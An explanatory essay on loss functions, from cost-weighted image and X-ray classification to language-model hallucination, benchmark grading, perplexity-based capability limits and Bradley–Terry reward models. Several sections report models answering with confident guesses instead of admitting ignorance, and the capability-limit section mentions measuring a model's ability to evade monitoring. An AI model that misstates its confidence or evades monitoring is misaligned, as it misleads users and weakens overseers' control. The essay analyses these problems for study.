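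With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimizing cross-entropy as a substitute for the error rate also minimizes errors. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so perfect training produces the true probabilities, and choosing the most likely class then makes as few errors as possible. Real networks fall short of this, so cross-entropy and the error rate can rank them differently. Suppose one classifier labels 99 of 100 pictures correctly, giving the right class a probability of 90% each time, but gives it one chance in a billion on the last picture. Its average cross-entropy is 0.31. Another classifier gives the right class 80% on 90 pictures and 40% on the ten it gets wrong. Its average is 0.29, which is a better score even though it makes ten times as many errors. In at least one prediction contest scored by log loss, an entrant lost first place because of a single confident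 mistake of this kind.

An old complaint about convenient substitutes is that the loss should come from the problem, and one chosen because it is easy to minimise may not behave like anything in the problem. This criticism is fair if only the labels matter, but weaker if people act on the probabilities, since someone who hears that a danger has one chance in a billion may take no precautions.

### What each confusion costs

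Suppose that q(y) is the probability that the true class is y, and c(a, y) is the cost of naming class a when the truth is y. The expected cost of naming a is

Σ c(a, y) q(y), summed over every class y.

If the loss is 1 for every wrong name and 0 for the right one, this sum equals 1 − q(a), which is smallest when a is the most likely class. Naming the most likely class is therefore the right policy for someone who considers all confusions equally bad.

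Few people who pick mushrooms would agree that every mistake is equally bad. Suppose an app gives a mushroom a 50% chance of being a field mushroom, 40% of being a horse mushroom and 10% of being a death cap. The first two are edible and the third can kill. The app names the field mushroom because it is the most likely. But if throwing away a good mushroom counts as a loss of 1 and eating a death cap as a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 100 for eating this mushroom and 0.9 for throwing it away.

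Cross-entropy doesn't reflect the difference during training either, because it depends only on the probability given to the true class. If the picture shows a field mushroom, a network that gives that class 60% has a loss of 0.51, whether the other 40% goes to the horse mushroom or the death cap. A perfect network would output the true probabilities anyway, but when the network is imperfect, the loss puts no extra weight on learning the distinctions that matter most to the cook.

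### Google Photos in 2015

In May 2015, Google released Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures by what they show. At the end of June, Jacky Alciné, a Black programmer in Brooklyn, found that it had labelled pictures of him and a Black friend as "gorillas", repeating a centuries-old racist insult. According to USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015), Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter, and a senior Google engineer, Yonatan Zunger, soon replied that this was "100% Not OK". Google apologised. Its first fix didn't work, so it stopped the app from using the label at all. Zunger said the company was also working on longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

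The block remained for years. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reports a test on 40,000 pictures in which the app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it was blocking those words. Searches for baboons and orangutans still worked.

The New York Times, in *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), found that Google's app returned no pictures of any of the apes or monkeys the newspaper searched for, and that Apple's app also failed on most primates. A Google spokesman said the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Google has since announced a search feature built on its Gemini models (Selier, *Ask Photos*, 2024), so the 2023 results may be out of date.

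In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) uses the case to criticise fixed loss functions. He considers it "almost certain" that Google's software minimised a loss that weighted every error equally. Mistaking a person for a gorilla would then have counted the same as mistaking a Norfolk terrier for a Norwich terrier. This is an inference, though a plausible one given how engineers usually trained such software. Russell accepts that it is unclear exactly how the error arose.

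Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology gave The New York Times a different explanation. They said that the training collection contained too few photos of Black people and that Google had not asked enough employees to test the feature before its release. Zunger also pointed to technical causes at the time, including obscured faces and the different contrast processing that different skin tones need, according to The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015).

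These explanations are compatible. A shortage of photos can explain why the software gave the wrong label a high probability, and a uniform loss can explain why it then displayed that label as readily as any other. The loss may also have worsened the effect of the shortage. Training minimises an average over pictures, so if 1% of the pictures show dark-skinned people, doubling the loss on those pictures raises the average by only about 1%.

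Better weights for different mistakes would probably have helped, but might not have been enough. Suppose Google had considered this mistake 10,000 times as bad as leaving a picture of a gorilla unlabelled. The app should then have shown the label only if the chance that the picture showed a person was below about 1 in 10,000. That rule would have stopped any doubtful label, but software trained on too few Black faces can make mistakes with high confidence, and its estimate might have been below even that threshold.

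Under the same rule, blocking the label altogether is the best choice if the mistake is bad enough, the label is of little use and nobody trusts the probabilities. The Google spokesman defended the block with essentially this reasoning. The block slightly inconveniences people who want to find their zoo photos.

The photos don't show how much harm each mistake does, so somebody has to supply that information. Zunger told reporters that the software had also labelled people of all races as dogs, according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015). In both cases the software labelled a person as an animal, but the mistakes do different amounts of harm because of the history of racism.

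Russell points out that with 5,000 labels, designers would have to supply costs for about 25 million possible mistakes. He suggests that software should treat the costs as uncertain, query its designers about which of two mistakes is worse, and leave some pictures unlabelled. Designers can also start with a coarser table of costs. A single high cost for labelling a person as any animal would cover thousands of pairs, even if it treated labelling a person as a dog the same as labelling them as a gorilla.

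Russell doesn't object to cross-entropy in software that only estimates probabilities and leaves the decision to another part of the system. He argues that even a safe AI system needs perception that is as accurate as possible. This is the argument for adjustment after training. Medicine is a good place to test it because doctors can often say roughly how much worse one error is than another.

### Treating at a probability of 1%

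Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If a patient has pneumonia with probability p, leaving her untreated has an expected cost of 99p, and treating her has an expected cost of 1 − p. Treatment is better when

99p > 1 − p, or p > 1/100.

The threshold for acting is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a missed case, as it was for the fire brigade. Treating a hundred patients who each have a 1% chance of pneumonia produces, on average, 99 false alarms and one case caught, so the loss from the false alarms equals the loss avoided by catching the case. A program that picked the more likely of "pneumonia" and "healthy" would recommend treatment only above 50%.

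An engineer can apply this rule to the probabilities from an ordinary network. The alternative is to include the costs in training, by multiplying the loss on each picture of pneumonia by 99. If the true probability is q and the network's output is p, the expected loss becomes

−99q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is smallest at

p = 99q/(99q + 1 − q).

A true probability of 1% becomes an output of exactly 50%, so choosing the class with the higher output leads to treatment above the same 1% threshold. With perfect learning, the two methods would make identical decisions.

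But networks don't learn perfectly, and engineers often weight mistakes by their seriousness during training, hoping the network will learn more about the cases that matter. In *Misaligned by Design*, the economists David Autor, Andrew Caplin, Daniel Martin and Philip Marx call this the aligned learning premise, but they found the opposite when they tested it.

### Weights during training or afterwards

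The economists used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with a single disease or with no finding. They also used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes. In most tests they gave one class 99 times the weight of each other class. They trained one set of networks on the weighted loss and another on plain cross-entropy, with five runs of each. They then adjusted the second set's outputs by multiplying each class's probability by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

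They graded both sets on the weighted loss, which only the first set had trained on. They also calculated a utility score, which counts correct labels, weighted by class. The table shows averages over the five runs. For the rare diseases row, they weighted each class in inverse proportion to how common it was, instead of using the 99-to-1 ratio.

| Class with extra weight | Loss: weighted training | Loss: adjusted afterwards | Utility: weighted training | Utility: adjusted afterwards |
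|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration of the lung | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Rare diseases generally | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

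Lower losses and higher utilities are better. The networks trained without the weights had a lower weighted loss in all seven conditions, by between 1.4% and 27%. In every condition except infiltration, the worst of their five runs beat the best run with the weights. For pneumonia, they were ahead after each of the 40 passes through the training data, so stopping earlier or later would not have changed the ranking.

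The gains in utility were smaller. Adjusting afterwards was never worse on average, but utility was the same to three decimal places for enlarged hearts and infiltration, and almost the same for cats. This is partly because many changes in a probability don't change the label. The gain for pneumonia was larger but noisier. About 0.3% of the training X-rays showed pneumonia. At that rate, the test set would contain roughly 55 cases, each heavily weighted, so a few labels that were right by chance could noticeably shift the score.

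Costs still had to enter somewhere. When the economists graded the plain networks on pneumonia without adjusting their outputs, weighted training did significantly better.

### Choosing a label and learning about the picture

*Misaligned by Design* explains the result by separating two roles of a loss function. The loss determines which output a network should choose, given what it has learned, and how much the network gains by learning more. Weighting the loss gives the right incentive for the choice but weakens the incentive to learn.

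The formula above turns a 5% probability of pneumonia into an output of 84%, a 20% probability into 96%, and a 50% probability into 99%. Once the probability is above a few per cent, the network can give nearly the same output whatever else the X-ray shows, so extracting more information from the X-ray hardly reduces its loss. Suppose half the patients in a group have pneumonia and the two classes' weights add up to 1. Learning to tell these patients apart perfectly reduces the loss by 0.35 per patient with equal weights, but by only 0.03 with weights of 99 to 1. Making all the weights larger wouldn't help, because engineers would have to lower the learning rate to keep training stable.

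The differences between patients in this group may still be worth including in the loss, even though a doctor who treats at 1% would treat them all. A network uses the same visual features for all its estimates, so what it learns by separating patients at 20% from patients at 50% probably also helps it separate those at 0.5% from those at 2%, where the treatment decision changes.

This theory is plausible, but the experiments don't show that it explains the whole gap. With unlimited data, a network that could find the lowest possible weighted loss could not do worse by training on it, so the gap must come from imperfect training, limited data or both. About 190 of the roughly 64,000 training X-rays showed pneumonia. With 99-to-1 weights, those X-rays carried almost a quarter of the total weight, so their peculiarities could easily have skewed what the network learned.

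A similar effect appears in the Gauss–Markov theorem, under which equal weights give the most precise estimate when all observations are equally noisy. The economists discuss this explanation and object that it would also predict that the plain network wins without adjustment, which did not happen. Their objection isn't decisive, because without the adjustment the two networks are trained to produce different outputs, so comparing them reveals little about which learned more from the X-rays. A better test would vary the number of pneumonia cases while keeping the weights fixed.

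### How widely the result applies

The weighted networks did worse in every condition, but the experiments covered only two kinds of image task and mostly one extreme ratio of weights. A ratio of 5 to 1 would distort the outputs much less. The number of classes may also matter. In earlier work on pneumonia with two classes, Caplin, Martin and Marx found an effect in the same direction that was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. In theory, weighting can also increase the reward for further learning when probabilities are near 0 or 1, so it might help on tasks where early learning is very easy.

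Earlier research on cost-sensitive training had mostly suggested that it makes little difference whether costs are added during training or afterwards, when the classifier's output is used to make a decision. In 2001 the computer scientist Charles Elkan conjectured that adding costs to training might not improve much on adding them to the decision. A 2022 comparison by Toon Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded that including costs in the decision matters more than whether they enter during training or afterwards. Weighted losses have also improved results on some benchmarks, which is one reason they are popular. There is therefore much less evidence that they do harm than that they are often unnecessary.

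Even when the two methods perform equally well, adjusting the threshold after training lets users who weigh mistakes differently share one network. A hospital that considers a missed case 99 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment treats patients whose predicted risk is above 1%, and a clinic with a ratio of 20 to 1 treats those above about 4.8%. If these ratios were built into the training, each would need its own network and would have to retrain it whenever a new treatment changed its ratio.

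This sharing depends on the probabilities being accurate, at least near the thresholds. If 3% of the patients to whom the network assigns a 0.5% probability actually have pneumonia, the hospital will leave untreated people it meant to treat. Engineers can check the probabilities against what happened to other patients, and correct them if they are consistently too high or too low. They need to check each group of patients separately, because a network can be accurate on average and still badly wrong about groups that were rare in its training data.

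## Language models trained to predict the next word

A language model is also a classifier, with the next token as the class. Software splits a text into tokens from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 or 200,000, and at each position the model gives every token on the list a probability, based on the text so far. Its loss is the same cross-entropy that image classifiers use, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that comes next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers reduce the average loss over trillions of tokens.

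The smooth slopes of cross-entropy are just as useful here as they are for images, and it has two further advantages for text. Nobody has to label anything, because every text already contains its own next words, whereas each chest X-ray needed a diagnosis. The losses also add up. The probability of a whole text is a product,

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

so minus its logarithm is the sum of the losses on the tokens. Developers can cut a library into blocks, spread the blocks over thousands of processors and add up the results.

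The loss also measures compression. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits to store, and one that it gives 1/2 takes 1 bit, so a model with a lower loss could compress the same text into a smaller file. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other methods in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. His argument is a stronger defence of the loss than convenience. Almost any knowledge lowers the loss a little. For example, a model needs some calculus to predict what follows "the derivative of x³ is", and knowing who did it helps a model predict the end of a detective story.

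### What a wrong word costs

As with the mushroom pictures, the loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct next word. Suppose a leaflet tells patients to take 5 mg of a drug, and the model gives "5" and "50" a probability of 50% each. The loss on that word is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the leaflet later mentions feeling "ill", and the model gives "ill" and "sick" 50% each, the loss is the same. Learning the right dose therefore reduces the loss by as much as learning which synonym the author prefers, though only a mistake about the dose could endanger a patient.

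Common text also counts for more than rare text, since the loss is an average over everything in the collection. If a phrase appears a million times, raising the probability of its last word from 50% to 50.5% lowers the total loss by about 10,000. If an obscure person's birthday appears once, learning it perfectly, instead of treating all 365 days as equally likely, lowers the total by ln 365, or 5.9. The small improvement on the common phrase therefore reduces the loss as much as learning about 1,700 such birthdays. Developers change how much each text counts when they delete duplicate pages or repeat sources they consider good, so in choosing the mixture of training text they also choose which errors matter.

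The loss function also encodes a preference about what the model leaves out. Suppose people finish a sentence in two ways, A and B, equally often. The table compares three models.

| Model | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of endings nobody writes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Narrow | 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 0% | 6.91 |
| Broad | 25% | 25% | 50% | 1.39 |

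The narrow model has five times the loss of the broad one, even though it would never write nonsense and the broad model would do so half the time. The loss penalizes a model heavily for giving almost no probability to something people do write, but fairly lightly for spreading probability over things they don't. Someone who only reads the models' output would probably rank the narrow one higher.

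Squared error also rewarded hedging in the weather models, but they could hedge only by averaging, which blurred the storm. A language model hedges by spreading its probability over many continuations. When it writes, software draws one of them, and the reader sees a specific sentence with no sign of the alternatives, which makes the hedging much harder to notice.

### Errors from true text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this loss produces plausible falsehoods, which they call hallucinations, even when every training text is true. In one example, they asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

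Their proof compares writing with judging. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and let |V| and |E| be the number of texts in each. Build a test in which half of the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test if we count a text as "judged valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

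error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the training data.

The bound follows from the two ways of misjudging a text. If the model accepts 10% of the errors, it gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it must write those errors more than 10% of the time. If a calibrated model rejects valid texts that make up 10% of the training data, it still puts about 10% of its probability on texts at or below the 1/|E| threshold. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and errors account for the rest. The bound has a factor of 2 because each kind of mistake affects only half of the test.

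Cross-entropy affects the bound through δ. Suppose a fraction a of the training text lies above the threshold and the model puts a fraction b of its probability there. If we multiply the probabilities above the threshold by s and rescale the whole distribution so that the total is still 1, the slope of the loss at s = 1 is b − a. Unless a and b are equal, a small change in s lowers the loss. Training therefore pushes δ towards zero, so a model can't avoid the bound on its error rate by being poorly calibrated.

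### Birthdays that appear once

Birthdays are hard to judge because no pattern connects them to names. A model that has never seen a person's birthday can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The number of errors this causes depends on how often people missing from the training data come up. Alan Turing found a way to estimate that frequency. If 20% of the mentions in a large sample are of people who appear in it only once, about 20% of further mentions will be of people who don't appear in it.

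Kalai and colleagues use this to show that a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of such birthdays wrong. They use the people who appear once only to estimate this rate. The model may well have memorised those people's birthdays, and the bound comes from people absent from its training data.

The exact theorem gives a weaker bound for small samples. With N training examples, the lower bound on the error rate is 20% minus 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, and it holds with 99% probability. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore be wrong at least about 8% of the time with a million examples, and about 18% with a hundred million. The paper also describes a calibrated method with an error rate close to 20%, so the bound could not be raised much above that.

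Language models also make errors for reasons other than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". A tokeniser may split the word into D, EEP, SEE and K, so the model doesn't receive the letters one by one. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out first and correctly counted one D.

The Brier score would lead to the same problem as cross-entropy, because any proper scoring rule rewards calibration. A model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 has described its ignorance correctly. The falsehood appears when software draws one of those dates and displays it as an answer. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program that looked up facts in a database and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would have a very high loss, because people rarely write "I don't know" in place of a fact.

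One fix, which worked for pneumonia, is to apply a threshold afterwards and show a date only if its probability is high enough. This is easy for dates in a fixed format. In ordinary prose, a person can state the same fact in hundreds of ways, so a low probability for one sentence may reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than the fact.

The theory has limits too. *Innovation* (2026) observes that an earlier version, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, counted any statement absent from the training documents as a hallucination, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated even when it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacked. The 2025 paper avoids this by letting the researcher define errors as falsehoods. It still assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, though mistakes in real text would presumably lead to more errors. The birthday bound also covers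 only facts without a pattern. A model might infer a drug's dose from those of similar drugs, in which case the count of facts seen once would overstate its errors.

### Grades that reward a guess

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it a useful assistant, and this stage can discourage false answers. Kalai and colleagues also claim that it doesn't discourage them enough, because developers want high scores on public tests and most tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

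Kalai and colleagues propose taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. A penalty of 1 point makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, 3 points above 75%, and 9 points above 90%. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, which doesn't match its own formula.) This is the fire alarm's rule again, with a wrong answer as the false alarm. The old American SAT exam took off a quarter of a point on questions with five choices, which corresponds to a t of 20%, so a blind guess earned nothing on average.

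In an example published alongside the paper in 2025, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The scores in the last two columns are per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Score without penalty | Score with a 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

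The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but it is wrong almost three times as often. With the penalty, the newer model is far ahead. Even so, it was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, so at that penalty it would have scored higher by declining them all. The comparison shows that developers can greatly change how often a model abstains, but not that grading caused the difference, since the two models differ in many other ways.

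Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its scoring guide an honest "I don't know" may still rank below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. They argue that adding a few tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests reward guessing. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair faults in software. Admitting that the fault couldn't be found scores the same as submitting a broken repair, though a programmer may spend an afternoon dealing with the broken repair.

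Training creates the same incentive to guess whenever the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, as it usually is under GRPO. If seven of a group of eight answers are "I don't know" and the eighth is a lucky guess, the guess gets a normalized reward of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Training then makes the model more likely to guess on similar questions.

Kalai and colleagues argued from incentives and didn't train a model under both kinds of grading. Mehul Damani and colleagues ran a closer test in 2025. They had models state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward, (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best q is p, and the expected reward is then p². The model therefore earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly.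 The stated confidences became much more accurate with no loss in the number of right answers, whereas training with the usual reward alone had made them less accurate. This reward doesn't teach a model to withhold answers, but readers can apply their own thresholds to the confidence it states.

Kalai and colleagues similarly propose that tests state the confidence threshold t in the instructions to each question. One model can then do best at every t by answering only when its confidence exceeds t. If the test doesn't state t, a model that answers whenever it is more than 50% confident will answer too often for a user who needs 90%. Either way, the model's confidence has to match its accuracy. At a threshold of 90%, a model that is 95% confident but right only 60% of the time loses 3 points per question on average.

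A single penalty also treats all wrong answers alike, just as the pretraining loss does. A wrong dose is penalized no more than a wrong birthday unless somebody sets a higher t for medical questions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that penalties based on real harm, though ideal, would be impractical because the harm depends on the application and the user. Plain accuracy is the right measure in some cases, such as when a computer can check a proof in a second. A wrong attempt then does almost no harm, and a model that keeps guessing is more useful than one that gives up.

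### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki published the company's pretraining loss figures and argued that developers should use them to compare models and set shared safety standards. He used perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. If these losses are in natural logarithms per token, perplexity fell only from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for that model, while the models became far more capable.

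A week later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, labs would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as the shared measure and called it the "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or describe what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

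Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

First, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The table gives figures for four OpenAI models, taken from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article. The last column is Anthropic's index of general capability.

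| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. The reasoning models o1 and o3 gain from writing out their working, and loss on somebody else's text doesn't measure that gain. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, although their capability index rose from 130 to 140.

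Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's chart the same way. Loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. A falling loss is therefore good evidence that models are improving, but we can't conclude that they have stopped improving just because loss is flat.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure the gap in models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models built on base models of equal perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If this holds for the leading labs, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, and labs under such a limit would probably put more effort into the later stages of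 training.

Kaplan's second objection is that labs could manipulate the number. In ordinary research, a lab wants its loss to be low, so it has every reason to measure it honestly. Under a limit, it would want a capable model with a high loss, which is easy to produce because the loss function heavily penalizes near-zero probabilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but may still be extremely capable. A lab could cheat more subtly by dividing the probability of one token in a thousand by e¹⁰⁰. This would raise the average loss by 0.1, enough to turn 0.76 into 0.86, with almost no effect on the other 999 tokens.

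Even accurately reported losses are hard to compare between labs. If two labs' models each have a total loss of 100 on the same page, but one lab's tokeniser cuts it into 100 tokens and the other's into 80, their average losses are 1.0 and 1.25, though both models predict the page equally well. The labs also use different test texts, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. An outside body could fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared text. Its choice of text would still matter, because an average barely reflects rare skills. If one token in 10,000 concerned breaking into computers, and a model's loss on those tokens fell from 2 to 1, its average loss would fall by only 0.0001.

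The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit meant to make AI safer could increase the share of training that depends on hand-built rewards, which have already caused problems in driving and reasoning.

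Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accept most of these criticisms but still support the proposal. They think auditors would catch the crudest cheating and that labs could amend a first standard over time. They worry more that labs would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so that progress would jump if the limit were lifted or broken. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, in which case the limit would come too late to prevent that.

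Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two labs disagree mainly about how much weight to give perplexity. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but unlike perplexity, they can't be calculated from the average log probability a model assigns to text.

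## One reward model for many people's preferences

After pretraining, developers tune a chat model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they pick. The chat model then learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that score well.

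The reward model outputs one number, r, for each answer. In the standard recipe, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, developers assume that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula. Equal scores give even odds, a 1-point lead gives a 73% chance of being preferred, and a 3-point lead gives 95%. The training loss is again cross-entropy, applied to the raters' choices.

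### A formula from chess

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the formula in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied it to people's choices between short video clips of an agent's behaviour and compared the resulting scores to Elo ratings in chess.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways to derive the model. One assumes that odds multiply, so if people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they prefer A to C by 6 to 1. Hamilton recalls being asked at a conference why he had chosen this model over its main alternative, and giving a vague answer about "analytic niceness and simplicity". The alternative uses a bell curve instead of the logistic function and usually gives very similar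 results, so the choice of curve matters less than the decision to give each answer a single score.

Using one reward model for many people's preferences is convenient because reinforcement learning needs one number to maximise. The loss is also convex in the scores, so there is only one best set of scores, apart from adding the same constant to all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that real choices also reflect fatigue, ambiguity and disagreement about values, and that the formula is useful because it gives a simple loss.

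Sun and Shen (2024) offer a better defence in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, and this is enough if there is one right order.

### Mild and strong preferences

Suppose 51 people slightly prefer answer A, 49 strongly prefer answer B, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer. A wins 51% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher by ln(51/49), or 0.04 points. If getting the preferred answer is worth 1 to each of A's supporters and 10 to each of B's, choosing B would produce a total benefit of 490 and choosing A only 51. But the comparisons would be the same if A's supporters were the ones who cared strongly.

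The comparisons still carry some information about how strongly people feel, because people who care less choose less consistently. If A's supporters care so little that they pick A only 60% of the time, while B's supporters pick B 99% of the time, A wins 31% of the comparisons and B ranks higher.

Developers can also ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Meta did this for its Llama 2 models in 2023, and trained the reward model to leave a wider gap between two answers' scores when raters saw a bigger difference. But *MixDPO* (2026) observes that even methods designed for diverse preferences generally assume that everyone's preferences are equally strong.

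### A voting rule nobody chose

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways that aren't included in a reward model's input, the model learns to rank answers by their Borda count, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. The Borda count is an old voting rule that ranks each option by how often voters prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

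If a share p of people prefer A to B, the slope of the loss with respect to A's score is σ(r(A) − r(B)) − p, the predicted share minus the actual one. At the best fit, the slopes for all of A's opponents add to zero, so the model predicts A's average win rate correctly even if it is wrong about every opponent. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by average win rate.

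Suppose raters compare a brief, a medium and a long answer to the same question. Sixty percent like the brief one best, then the medium, then the long. The other 40% like the medium one best, then the long, then the brief.

| Answer | Preferred to brief | Preferred to medium | Preferred to long | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
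| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A majority prefers the brief answer to each of the others, but the medium one gets the highest score. The fitted scores imply that 58% of people prefer the medium answer to the brief one, but only 40% do. If the developers had left out the long answer, which nobody likes best, the brief one would have won. Its supporters could also make it win by falsely claiming to prefer the long answer to the medium one, which would lower the medium answer's average to 40%.

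According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), one failure of the Borda rule is that it can pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head. In this example, the rule's choice of the medium answer over the brief one seems reasonable, because nobody ranks the medium answer last and 40% rank the brief one last. It is harder to defend a result that depends on which other answers happened to be in the comparison.

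Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooling raters' comparisons ranks answers by average benefit if the differences between raters amount to the same kind of random noise on every answer. The ranking can be wrong when an answer matters a great deal to a few people. They give the example of a college-admissions assistant that could mention Pell Grants, which help low-income American students. Suppose the information annoys 80% of users by 1 unit and benefits the other 20% by 50 units. Mentioning the grants then has an average benefit of 9.2 units but loses 80% of the comparisons. They also proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons, however many there are. But they point out that giving extreme preferences less weight can be a safeguard, since catering to the people who hold them could be dangerous.

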